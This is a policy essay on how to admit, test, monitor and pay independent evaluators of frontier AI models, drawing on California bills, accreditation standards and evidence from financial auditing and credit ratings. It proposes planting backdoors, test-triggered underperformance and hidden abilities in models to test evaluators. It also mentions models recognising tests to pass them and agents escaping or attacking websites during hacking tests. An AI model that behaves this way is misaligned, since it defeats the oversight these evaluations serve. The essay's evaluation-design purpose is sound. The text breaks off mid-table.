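Even a simple register is expensive to run. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. Split among 500 auditors, those sums would come to $10,000 to $20,000 each, but with only 50 auditors each would owe $100,000 to $200,000, which a small non-profit would struggle to pay. A frontier list would have fewer than 50 members at first, so it would need funding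 from sources other than applicants.

### Independence

Both California laws let the audited company pay the auditor, though SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped build, and bars individuals from auditing work they were responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. It forbids auditors to seek or accept a job at the company only during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job at a company they had audited.

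Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose their shares, since experts without ties to the industry are scarce. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties.

Dependence on one client is harder to avoid. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get 17% of its income from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues think the threshold for frontier AI may have to be higher. An evaluator could also stay below the threshold by taking other work, such as testing ordinary business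 software, but it would then have less time for frontier models.

Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An examiner can inspect an applicant's accounts, but no document records what the applicant decided not to say. The applicant's past reports provide some evidence, and the remaining risk of self-censorship depends on who assigns evaluators to developers.

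### The accreditation chain

In many industries, the authority that relies on test results has a specialised accreditor examine the testers. In March 2026, for example, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess high-risk biometric AI systems, according to Biometric Update. Like BSI, DEKRA had not announced its designation as a notified body by October.

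International standards cover each link in this chain. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, requires them to be impartial, forbids them from selling the kinds of services they accredit, and makes them reassess each accredited organisation at regular intervals.

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories. The accreditor checks that a laboratory has competent staff, has validated its methods, knows how uncertain its measurements are and compares its results with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, whose staff rely more on professional judgement, as an engineer does when examining a lift. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify companies' AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A company's AI management system is its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI risks.

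A frontier evaluator's work resembles all of these. Running a fixed set of hacking tests is laboratory work, while judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough is closer to inspection. Checking that the developer follows its own risk procedures is like certifying a management system.

Accreditation under these standards would tell an outsider that an evaluator keeps proper records, uses qualified people and has rules against conflicts of interest, which is useful to know, especially about a young organisation. But while a laboratory that tests steel can check its equipment against a sample of known strength, no comparable sample exists for a model's ability to deceive. An evaluator could get the same result in every test and still be wrong because it never found the prompts or tools that bring out what the model can do. Likewise, a firm could be excellent at certifying management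 systems but unable to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities.

The standards also change slowly. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. An accreditor might approve a method for testing chatbots just as developers release agents that work unsupervised for days.

### The case for formal credentials, and who makes it

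Accredited audit firms want rules about who may work as an evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the White House Accord doesn't define a qualified or independent assessor. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation as a further check where appropriate. The article discloses that Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assurance.

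*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects the public and also keeps careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would benefit from a rule that excluded unaccredited competitors, but their argument is still sound, because without an entry test, an evaluator that does four days' work can underbid one that does twenty.

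The objection to formal credentials is that they reward what an accreditor can easily check, such as signed forms and complete files. A large audit firm has departments for producing these, while a group of researchers who are unusually good at getting models to misbehave may not. For example, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in came from two non-profits rather than audit firms.

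AB 1405 already gives licensed accountants an easier route. They automatically satisfy its rules on independence, competence and the content of reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If someone complains about an accountant, California's accountancy board investigates. Accountancy standards require general professional competence, but that may not include knowing how to test a model for biological risks.

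Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Sensible rules for the list would therefore accept accreditation as evidence of good records and impartiality, let small organisations show these in other ways, and require every applicant to show that it can find faults.

### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

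The most direct way to test whether an evaluator can find faults is to give it a system with known faults and count how many it reports. The examiners might train a model to drop its safeguards when it sees a certain phrase, or to do badly whenever it recognises a test. They might switch off a filter in one language, or add to the company's records a release form signed before the tests were finished. The applicant would get the time and access that the agreement promises for real evaluations.

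Suppose the examiners plant 20 flaws and set a pass mark of 16. If an evaluator has the same chance *p* of finding each flaw, and finding one does not affect its chance of finding another, then its chance of passing a test with *n* flaws and a pass mark of *m* is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of n.

| Test | Evaluator finds 90% of flaws | Finds 80% | Finds 60% |
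|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flaws, pass mark 16 | passes 96% of the time | 63% | 5% |
| 5 flaws, pass mark 4 | 92% | 74% | 34% |

The longer test separates the good evaluator from the poor one very well. The shorter test has the same percentage pass mark, but the poor evaluator passes it a third of the time, with a 7.8% chance of finding all five flaws (0.6⁵) and a 25.9% chance of finding exactly four (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4). Neither test helps much in deciding about the evaluator in the middle.

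Retakes make these figures worse. With three attempts, the poor evaluator would pass the 5-flaw test at least once 71% of the time and the 20-flaw test about 15% of the time. Applicants who fail should therefore have to wait and explain what they have changed before trying again.

The test also has to be long enough in each risk area. Suppose the 20 flaws are divided equally among biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. An evaluator could find only one of the five flaws in biology and all 15 in the other areas, and still pass with 16. If the examiners instead required four out of five in every area, the test in each area would have the same weakness as the short test. To test all four areas properly, they would need about 80 flaws.

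A 20-flaw test may be less informative than it seems, because an evaluator that doesn't know a certain technique will miss every flaw that requires it. If the flaws came in five groups of four, and an evaluator found either all or none of each group, the test would have the same pass rates as the 5-flaw test. The examiners should therefore vary the flaws as much as they can. They should also include some parts of the system that work properly, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by calling everything suspicious.

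Such a test is much harder to build for risks that nobody has observed yet. Examiners can only plant flaws they have thought of, probably based on past accidents and published research that a diligent applicant has also read. A model trained to hide its abilities on command may be easier to catch than one that came to hide them in a way its developers did not intend. An evaluator that passes has shown that it can find known kinds of flaw, which makes it more likely to find unknown kinds, though nobody can say how much more likely.

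Examiners can reduce this problem by adding new flaws after every serious incident, before the details are public. They can also give credit for finding real faults they did not plant. For biological weapons, they should use harmless substitutes, because a test that required a model with real weapons knowledge would create the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Security, containment and trial work

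Small evaluators may have weak security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use devices that the developer issues and monitors, or work on the developer's premises. An evaluator that agreed to do all sensitive work this way would need less security of its own, and it could join the list on that condition. An evaluator that wanted to keep a model on its own computers should first have to let professional attackers try to steal something from those computers.

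Evaluators also have to keep their tests from doing harm. Jefferson Public Radio noted that AI agents undergoing hacking tests in 2026 attacked business and government websites. An evaluator that runs such tests needs a network that the agent cannot leave, passwords that work nowhere else, and someone watching who can stop the agent. The examiners could give the applicant a practice network with an opening to the internet, use a harmless program in place of the agent, and check whether the applicant closes the opening before starting the test.

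The last check before admission should be a real evaluation, which the applicant would carry out alongside a listed evaluator with the same access. Each would write its report before seeing the other's. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If the two reports disagreed, someone would have to look into the reasons, because the disagreement would not prove that the newcomer was wrong.

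A new evaluator can't get experience with unreleased models until a developer gives it a trial. If developers were free to refuse, they could keep a strict newcomer off the list. The agreement should therefore require each developer to host a few trial evaluators every year.

### One pass mark or several grades

A list with a single pass mark is easy to understand, but the same mark has to serve for both a three-week test of a chatbot and a two-year examination of a whole company. A mark high enough for the examination will exclude evaluators who could do the test well.

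The June 2026 version of California's SB 813 proposed a list with two levels. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether a system met the legal minimum, and designated organisations would have judged whether it substantially exceeded that minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called the second group "super-auditors". The legislature removed both standards in August.

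Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed accreditation programme, whose lowest tier would cover basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify partly through their staff's credentials. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The programme could also train university researchers, who already have many of the skills.

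They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit instead of the auditor. Readers can place more confidence in the conclusion of a higher-level audit because the auditors had more access and took less on trust. The costs are the authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Who does the audit | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of the model; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
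| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with specialists as needed | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems and relevant staff | Several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
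| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought no one was doing better than Level 1. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. SecureBio's four days with Astra would be too short even for Level 1, which typically takes at least a few weeks. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for Level 2, though the level also depends on what Apollo's staff can see there.

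A graded list could combine the two ideas. Each entry would list the risks an evaluator may test and the highest level at which it may work, for example "biological risks, up to Level 2". A small team that is strong in one area could then join early and extend its entry later.

Under a graded list, developers might hire an evaluator with the lowest grade and announce that an approved evaluator had examined their model. The agreement should therefore set a minimum grade for each type of model and risk, and every report should state the evaluator's grade on its first page. With those two rules, a graded list is better than a single pass mark, because a mistake in approving a new evaluator would at first affect only narrow or less important work.

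### The decision, and a list open to competitors

The American system for certifying workplace equipment shows how a list can be selective and still let in new competitors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical and other products to be certified by an approved laboratory. Its rules used to name two laboratories, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A smaller laboratory, MET, took legal action, and in 1988 OSHA replaced the names with published criteria under which any laboratory could apply for approval.

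OSHA calls the laboratories it accepts Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. Each must have suitable staff and equipment, be completely independent of the products' manufacturers and users, and handle complaints fairly. It must also inspect factories to check that products still match the sample it tested. OSHA examines each applicant, publishes a preliminary finding, invites public comments and then publishes its decision. It recognises a laboratory for five years, and only for particular test standards, so a laboratory recognised for power tools may not be recognised for fire alarms. For those standards, its certificate counts as much as an older, more famous competitor's.

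A list of AI evaluators could copy most of this. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would make it harder for established evaluators to keep rivals out, which may also matter under competition law. But OSHA's laboratories test products against detailed written standards, and they are a weak precedent for independence because manufacturers choose and pay them.

Secret tests make it harder to explain a rejection. A rejected applicant can't contest a result if it doesn't know what it missed, but telling the applicant would reveal the flaws. The examiners could name the risk area where it fell short and show it a few flaws that they won't use again. An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision and who can see the whole test. An expert appeal panel would probably notice if the examiners had marked a correct answer wrong because they hadn't thought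 of it.

### Staying on the list and coming off it

If a small evaluator's only two biologists leave, its approval for biological risks no longer reflects what it can do. Listed evaluators should therefore report the loss of key staff at once and be tested on a new set of planted flaws every year or two. Under SB 813, designated organisations will report each year on their methods and on any changes to their funding, governance or application. However, the law does not require anyone to retest them and sets no end date for designations.

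The body that keeps the list should also check the work evaluators have done. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit. Repeating every audit would be too expensive, but repeating about one in ten would give evaluators a reason to be careful. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their quality. Sharing results would cost much less than repeating audits, though outsiders could not see the confidential evidence.

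SB 813 gives a reasonable list of grounds for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency's procedures must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, serious misstatements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. They must also cover any conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence.

Missing a single flaw should not be enough to remove an evaluator from the list. An evaluator that finds 90% of flaws has about an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20, so a rule that removed evaluators for one miss would soon empty the list. A pattern of misses can justify removal, as can a report that claims tests the evaluator never ran.

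The procedure also has to protect evaluators from retaliation by developers. AB 1405 requires the agency to give an auditor written notice of the reasons for removing it and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. A frontier list should do the same. A developer's complaint should not automatically suspend an evaluator, because developers could then quickly stop an unwelcome evaluation by complaining. Immediate suspension makes sense when waiting could do harm, for example after confidential material is stolen or an agent escapes from a test. The evaluator should then get a hearing within days.

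Once an evaluator is off the list, someone has to decide whether its old reports still count. If it was removed because staff had left, reports from before they left can still count. If it invented results, another evaluator should examine every model whose developer relied on its reports, starting with the most capable. Developers that hired it in good faith should get a fixed period to find a replacement.

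## How many evaluators to admit: strict lists, open lists and shared blind spots

A strict admission test produces a short list, which keeps developers from hiring weak evaluators. But the few evaluators on it may not have time to test every model, they can charge more, and they will repeat their mistakes at every developer they serve. A long list provides more staff and more ways of looking for problems. It also gives developers a better chance of finding a lenient evaluator, and strict evaluators may become more lenient to keep their clients.

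Nobody can measure this trade-off in AI yet, because developers have never worked under an approved list. The closest evidence comes from financial auditing and credit rating. Most of it favours short lists, but more weakly than the best-known studies suggest.

### How many teams the work would take

Suppose six developers each release four models or major updates a year, and each release needs 20 working days of testing for each of the four risks that the model duty covers. That makes 96 evaluations a year. A team that works 220 days a year can complete at most 11, so the developers would need at least nine teams. Since few teams can test for more than one risk, a more realistic minimum is three teams per risk, or 12 in all.

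Even 12 teams would be enough only if the releases were spread evenly over the year. If all six developers wanted to release in the same month, the three biology teams could test three of the models, and the other three developers would have to wait four weeks. To avoid waiting, the list would need six teams per risk, or 24 in all, and twice as many if two evaluators examined every model.

Many of the field's few dozen organisations do other kinds of work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR he expects the shortage of testing time to get worse. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said academics, government agencies and civil society groups could also do the testing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia. For example, a university group that knows a lot about viruses but has no lawyers or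 secure offices could join the list this way.

Large American companies have long had to choose their financial auditors from a very short list. In a 2008 report, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 82% of the Fortune 1000 companies saw their choice as limited to three firms or fewer, and about 60% thought competition was insufficient. Most small companies were satisfied with their options. Small companies were also moving to smaller auditors, and the share of companies with revenue under $100 million that used the four largest firms fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006. Frontier AI developers are more like the large companies, because few outside evaluators can handle the work.

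A short list is also vulnerable if one evaluator leaves. *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013) models what clients would lose if one of the four largest audit firms closed. It treats the four as offering different services, so a client might not find an equally good match among the remaining three. The problem would be worse in AI, where a developer that lost its biology evaluator could not turn to a specialist in cyberattacks.

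### When weak auditors left the market

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to regulate the auditors of listed companies. The board began inspecting audit firms in 2003. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) examined audit firms with fewer than 100 clients registered with the US securities regulator and found that more than 600 of them left the market after the Act.

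DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided the profession's own peer reviews or broken the new regulator's rules, and that reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had improved audits by giving low-quality firms a reason to leave.

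Part of the comparison is weak evidence, because a firm that already plans to give up its listed clients has little reason to follow a new regulator's rules. The going concern result is stronger evidence, though a stricter auditor is not always more accurate.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, studied the same exits but judged auditors by their clients' accounts. They measured how far reported profits depended on managers' discretion and how likely clients were to correct their accounts later. They did not find that the departing firms had done worse work, by these measures, than the small firms that replaced them. These measures are imperfect too, since a good auditor can have a client with bad accounts. The two studies suggest that inspections drive out firms with poor procedures, but they do not settle whether those firms' audits were less reliable.

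This is better evidence for inspecting evaluators than for limiting their number, because the regulator set no maximum and firms decided whether staying was worth the trouble. The same could happen on an AI list whose members were regularly retested.

However, American companies could lose 600 auditors and still find others. If inspections drove away half of the AI evaluators, there might be nobody left to test for some risks. Inspections also cost small organisations a larger share of their income, so some of the first evaluators to leave might be small but excellent.

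### When a third rating agency grew

A credit rating agency grades companies and their bonds by how likely the companies are to repay their debts. The companies usually pay for the ratings, and investors use them for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

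*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) relies on the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. If competition affected the two older agencies, their ratings should have changed more in industries like real estate.

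Becker and Milbourn found three signs that quality fell as Fitch's share rose.

1. Ratings went up. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, company ratings were 0.19 of a step higher on average. That is about the same as moving one company in five up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the effect fell to about one in nine and was less statistically certain.
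2. Ratings became less informative about the value of bonds, as measured by the interest that investors demanded.
3. Ratings predicted defaults less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis.

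Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. An agency can risk annoying a paying client if its good name will bring in enough profit later, and a new competitor reduces that later profit. Investors are also slow to notice a decline in rating quality, because a company may default many years after being rated.

Evaluator shopping is a less likely explanation, at least for these bonds. Moody's and S&P rated almost all of them whether or not the company paid, so a company could not avoid a harsh rating by going to Fitch. The older agencies apparently became more generous themselves.

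Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. This contradicts the first finding and makes the other two less certain, since all three use the same measure of competition.

The US securities regulator has an official list of credit rating agencies whose ratings banks and insurers can use to meet legal requirements. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), a research summary from a Hong Kong university, reports that after a Japanese agency, JCR, gained this recognition, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with its ratings elsewhere. The researchers concluded that global agencies are stricter when they have more market power. But an agency with little competition might be too strict, so the higher ratings were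 not necessarily worse.

More competition can also improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when the number of agencies rose from one to two. They think reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. Supervision may help too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' ratings, found that regulatory pressure on agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

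AI evaluators face some of the same pressures. Developers choose them, and it may take years to discover that an evaluator was too lenient, if anyone ever does. In one respect the danger is greater than it was with Fitch, because Moody's could rate a company from public accounts, while an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's help. A developer can therefore stop a strict evaluator from testing its models by refusing to work with it. But an evaluator that takes no fees from developers, such as METR, would lose only access, not income, if a developer dropped it.

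Ratings are therefore a reason to be careful about admitting more evaluators as long as developers choose which one to hire. That reason is much weaker if someone else chooses, because an evaluator then gains no work by being lenient.

### What a single evaluator might choose to reveal

Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 paper *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* gives a reason to doubt that having only one evaluator is safest, even if competition makes evaluators lenient. He modelled a seller who knows how good a product is, buyers who don't, and a certifier who can find out. The certifier first announces its fee and how much it will reveal. The seller then decides whether to pay for certification.

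Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. They also expect every seller to get certified, so they assume that a product without a certificate is worth 0. If the certifier reveals only that the seller came to it, buyers will pay 50, the average, for any certified product. The certifier can charge just under 50, and every seller will pay, even one whose product is worth 100, because an uncertified product would sell for nothing.

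Revealing everything would earn the certifier much less, because sellers with poor products would no longer pay to have buyers learn the truth. The certifier's best fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would collect an average of 12.5 per seller instead of nearly 50. When some products are so bad that nobody should buy them, the certifier earns the most by revealing only that a product meets a minimum standard.

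Competition can change this, because a second certifier could attract sellers of good products by offering to tell buyers how good the products are. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know about a product.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The certifier wants only profit, measures quality perfectly at no cost and always keeps its promise about what it will reveal. Sellers cannot improve their products, and buyers understand exactly what a certificate means. But AI evaluators make mistakes, some do not seek profit, and a developer can repair its model after a bad report.

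The certifiers in Lizzeri's model also cannot lie, so they can compete only by revealing more, whereas rating agencies can compete by giving generous ratings too. This helps explain why Lizzeri is more optimistic about competition than Becker and Milbourn.

His model does, however, show why an agreement should not let a single evaluator publish only the word "approved". A monopolist might find this very profitable. If the agreement required full reports, the evaluator would have much less freedom to withhold information from buyers, although it could still charge a high fee.

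### Six models with the same flaw

Even an honest evaluator with no interest in profit would sometimes miss flaws. Suppose six developers' models have the same flaw, perhaps because they were all trained with the same technique, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If one evaluator tests all six models with the same method, it will find the flaw in all of them or in none, so there is a 20% chance that all six pass with the flaw.

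If six evaluators test one model each, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six miss the flaw is 0.2⁶, or about 0.006%. The expected number of misses is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 in both cases. Having more evaluators makes it very unlikely that nobody notices the flaw, even though each evaluator is no better at finding it.

Using six independent evaluators instead of one also makes it more likely that somebody misses the flaw. The chance that at least one model passes with the flaw rises from 20% to 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). The extra evaluators are therefore useful mainly if they tell each other what they find. An agreement should require an evaluator that discovers a serious flaw to report it at once to the body that keeps the list, which could then describe the flaw to the evaluators of the other five models without naming the developer.

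Real evaluators would not be fully independent, because they read the same research and use some of the same tools. Suppose that for a share *c* of flaws they all succeed or fail together, and that for the rest their mistakes are independent. If *n* evaluators divide the six models among them, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is

P(all miss) = 0.2c + (1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ.

| Evaluators sharing the six models | Fully independent (c = 0) | Together on 10% of flaws | Together on 25% of flaws |
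|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

Adding a second and third evaluator makes it much less likely that every evaluator misses a flaw. Beyond three, a small overlap in blind spots matters more than the number of evaluators. With a 10% overlap, six evaluators are about 300 times as likely to all miss the flaw as six fully independent ones.

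Government testing institutes have already found limits in a shared tool. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews three joint exercises by the international network of these institutes. In the second, Singapore's institute tested two models in ten languages on its own platform and used an AI model to score the answers. The AI scorer disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

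The institutes caught these errors because people checked the scores. If every evaluator on an approved list had used the same scorer without these checks, they would have made similar mistakes in the same languages, and their agreement would have made the scores look correct.

Models can also cause evaluators to make the same mistake. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models recognising tests and changing their behaviour to pass. A model that did this could fool six organisations if it could recognise all of their tests. A seventh evaluator that used similar tests would add little, but one that studied the model's internal workings or records of its real use might find the problem.

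The body that keeps the list should ask applicants which tools, test questions and subcontractors they use, because evaluators that share these may miss the same flaws. Three consortia that all hire the same biologist amount to one evaluator for biological risks. When two applicants are equally good at finding planted flaws, the one that finds flaws the current members miss would add more to the list.

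### Who cannot get the role

Some people who might notice different flaws have little chance of joining. Adan and colleagues examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation, who controlled computing and model access, and whether the evaluators could publish and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

Cost was an obstacle in most of these projects, but they often needed steady funding more than large sums. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition, and a foundation grant paid for them. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, needed five short-term sources of money and computing. None of the twelve projects had a permanent team with its own computing and several years of funding. Such a team could test each new model as it came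 out.

Access was even scarcer. No project documented access to a model before its release or to the internal workings of a company's private model, so all their evidence came too late to affect a release. Uhura, another set of tests, evaluated OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, and several team members worked at the company. The team could publish its results, but OpenAI could have withdrawn the credits.

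Location matters too, even within official partnerships. For the exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models in the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role, and they may omit some of the work.

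Only two of the twelve projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence, and African organisations controlled the design and resources of both. The researchers acknowledge that the link between control and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight projects in which an African evaluator tested models documented meeting every condition in AEF-1. An admission list that required past work to meet that standard would have excluded all eight. They also point out that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet it. The developer or the funder often controls whether an evaluator can.

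Most of these groups tested language skills, speech recognition or medical knowledge, and would not be obvious candidates to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But Kiswahili speakers noticed that models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of a harmful answer anyway. An evaluator that works only in English would miss this. The list could have an entry for safety testing in particular languages, and the agreement could fund the computing these evaluators need. Developers should also offer some of their trial places for new evaluators to groups outside the United States and Britain, and give them access to the model itself rather than only to answers another team has collected.

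### Setting the number

The list should have no maximum, but it should have a minimum number of evaluators for each risk. A fixed limit would keep out good applicants once the places were full, and it would be harder to defend under competition law than a published standard that anyone can try to meet. Three evaluators would be a reasonable starting minimum. They could handle the releases in the example above if those are well spaced, and adding the third still considerably reduces the chance that all the evaluators miss the same problem. As more evaluators qualify, the minimum could rise to six, which would cover a month in which every developer has a new model.

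At first, a risk may have only one good evaluator. Lowering the pass mark to admit three would defeat the purpose of the list. It would be better to pair that evaluator with a government institute, or with a promising applicant that has not yet qualified, and to state in each report that only one approved evaluator took part.

The agreement should also limit how much of the work one evaluator can do. If the list has six evaluators for cyberattacks but five developers use the same one, it offers little more protection from shared mistakes than a list of two. A simple rule would bar any evaluator from being the only one to test more than half of the developers' models for the same risk in a year. With six developers, an evaluator could be the only one testing for three of them, and any others it worked for would need a second evaluator.

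## Who assigns the evaluator and who pays

An approved list excludes evaluators that failed the admission test, but a developer can still hire the most lenient one that passed. Suppose the list has three evaluators for cyberattack risks, which find 95%, 85% and 75% of serious flaws. If a model has one such flaw, a developer that always picks the weakest evaluator gets a clean report 25% of the time. If the evaluator were drawn by lot, that would fall to 15%. Developers would also get better at picking lenient evaluators, because the reports that the agreement makes evaluators publish would show which ones tend to find less.

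A developer could also hire several evaluators and publish only the report it likes best. If each evaluator independently finds a given flaw 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* reports omits it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. If the developer must publish every report, the flaw stays hidden only when all *n* evaluators miss it, which has a probability of 0.2ⁿ.

| Evaluators hired | Developer publishes the best report: chance that it is clean | All reports are public: chance that none mentions the flaw |
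|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Five evaluators would almost certainly find the flaw between them, but a developer that can hide four of their reports has a two-in-three chance of looking clean. Shopping for a favorable report helps the developer slightly less when evaluators share blind spots, because a second attempt often gives the same result as the first. If the evaluators all succeed or fail together on a quarter of flaws, at least one of the five reports is clean 55% of the time. Shopping also helps less when a model has many flaws. With three independent flaws, at least one of the five reports is completely clean only about 4% of the time, although the developer may be satisfied with the mildest report it can get.

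Selective publication is fairly easy to prevent. Before getting access to a model, an evaluator would register the evaluation with the body that keeps the list of approved evaluators. Every registered evaluation would have to end in a public report, even if the developer cancelled it halfway. The rule should cover all work that listed evaluators do on unreleased models, because a developer could otherwise hire five evaluators as "advisers" and then ask the least critical one for an official report.

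Registration does not stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, and their choice matters more when an evaluator's income depends on it. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many AI evaluators are small enough to become dependent on a single developer's contracts.

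### An approved list that failed, and what replaced it

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had approved environmental auditors since 1996. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire one every year. The written rules were strict. Each audit team needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

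Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A proper audit of a typical plant cost about $800 because it required three visits and laboratory tests. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants of a certain type around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random, made four changes for them, and left the other 240 under the old rules.

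1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 per plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

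Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
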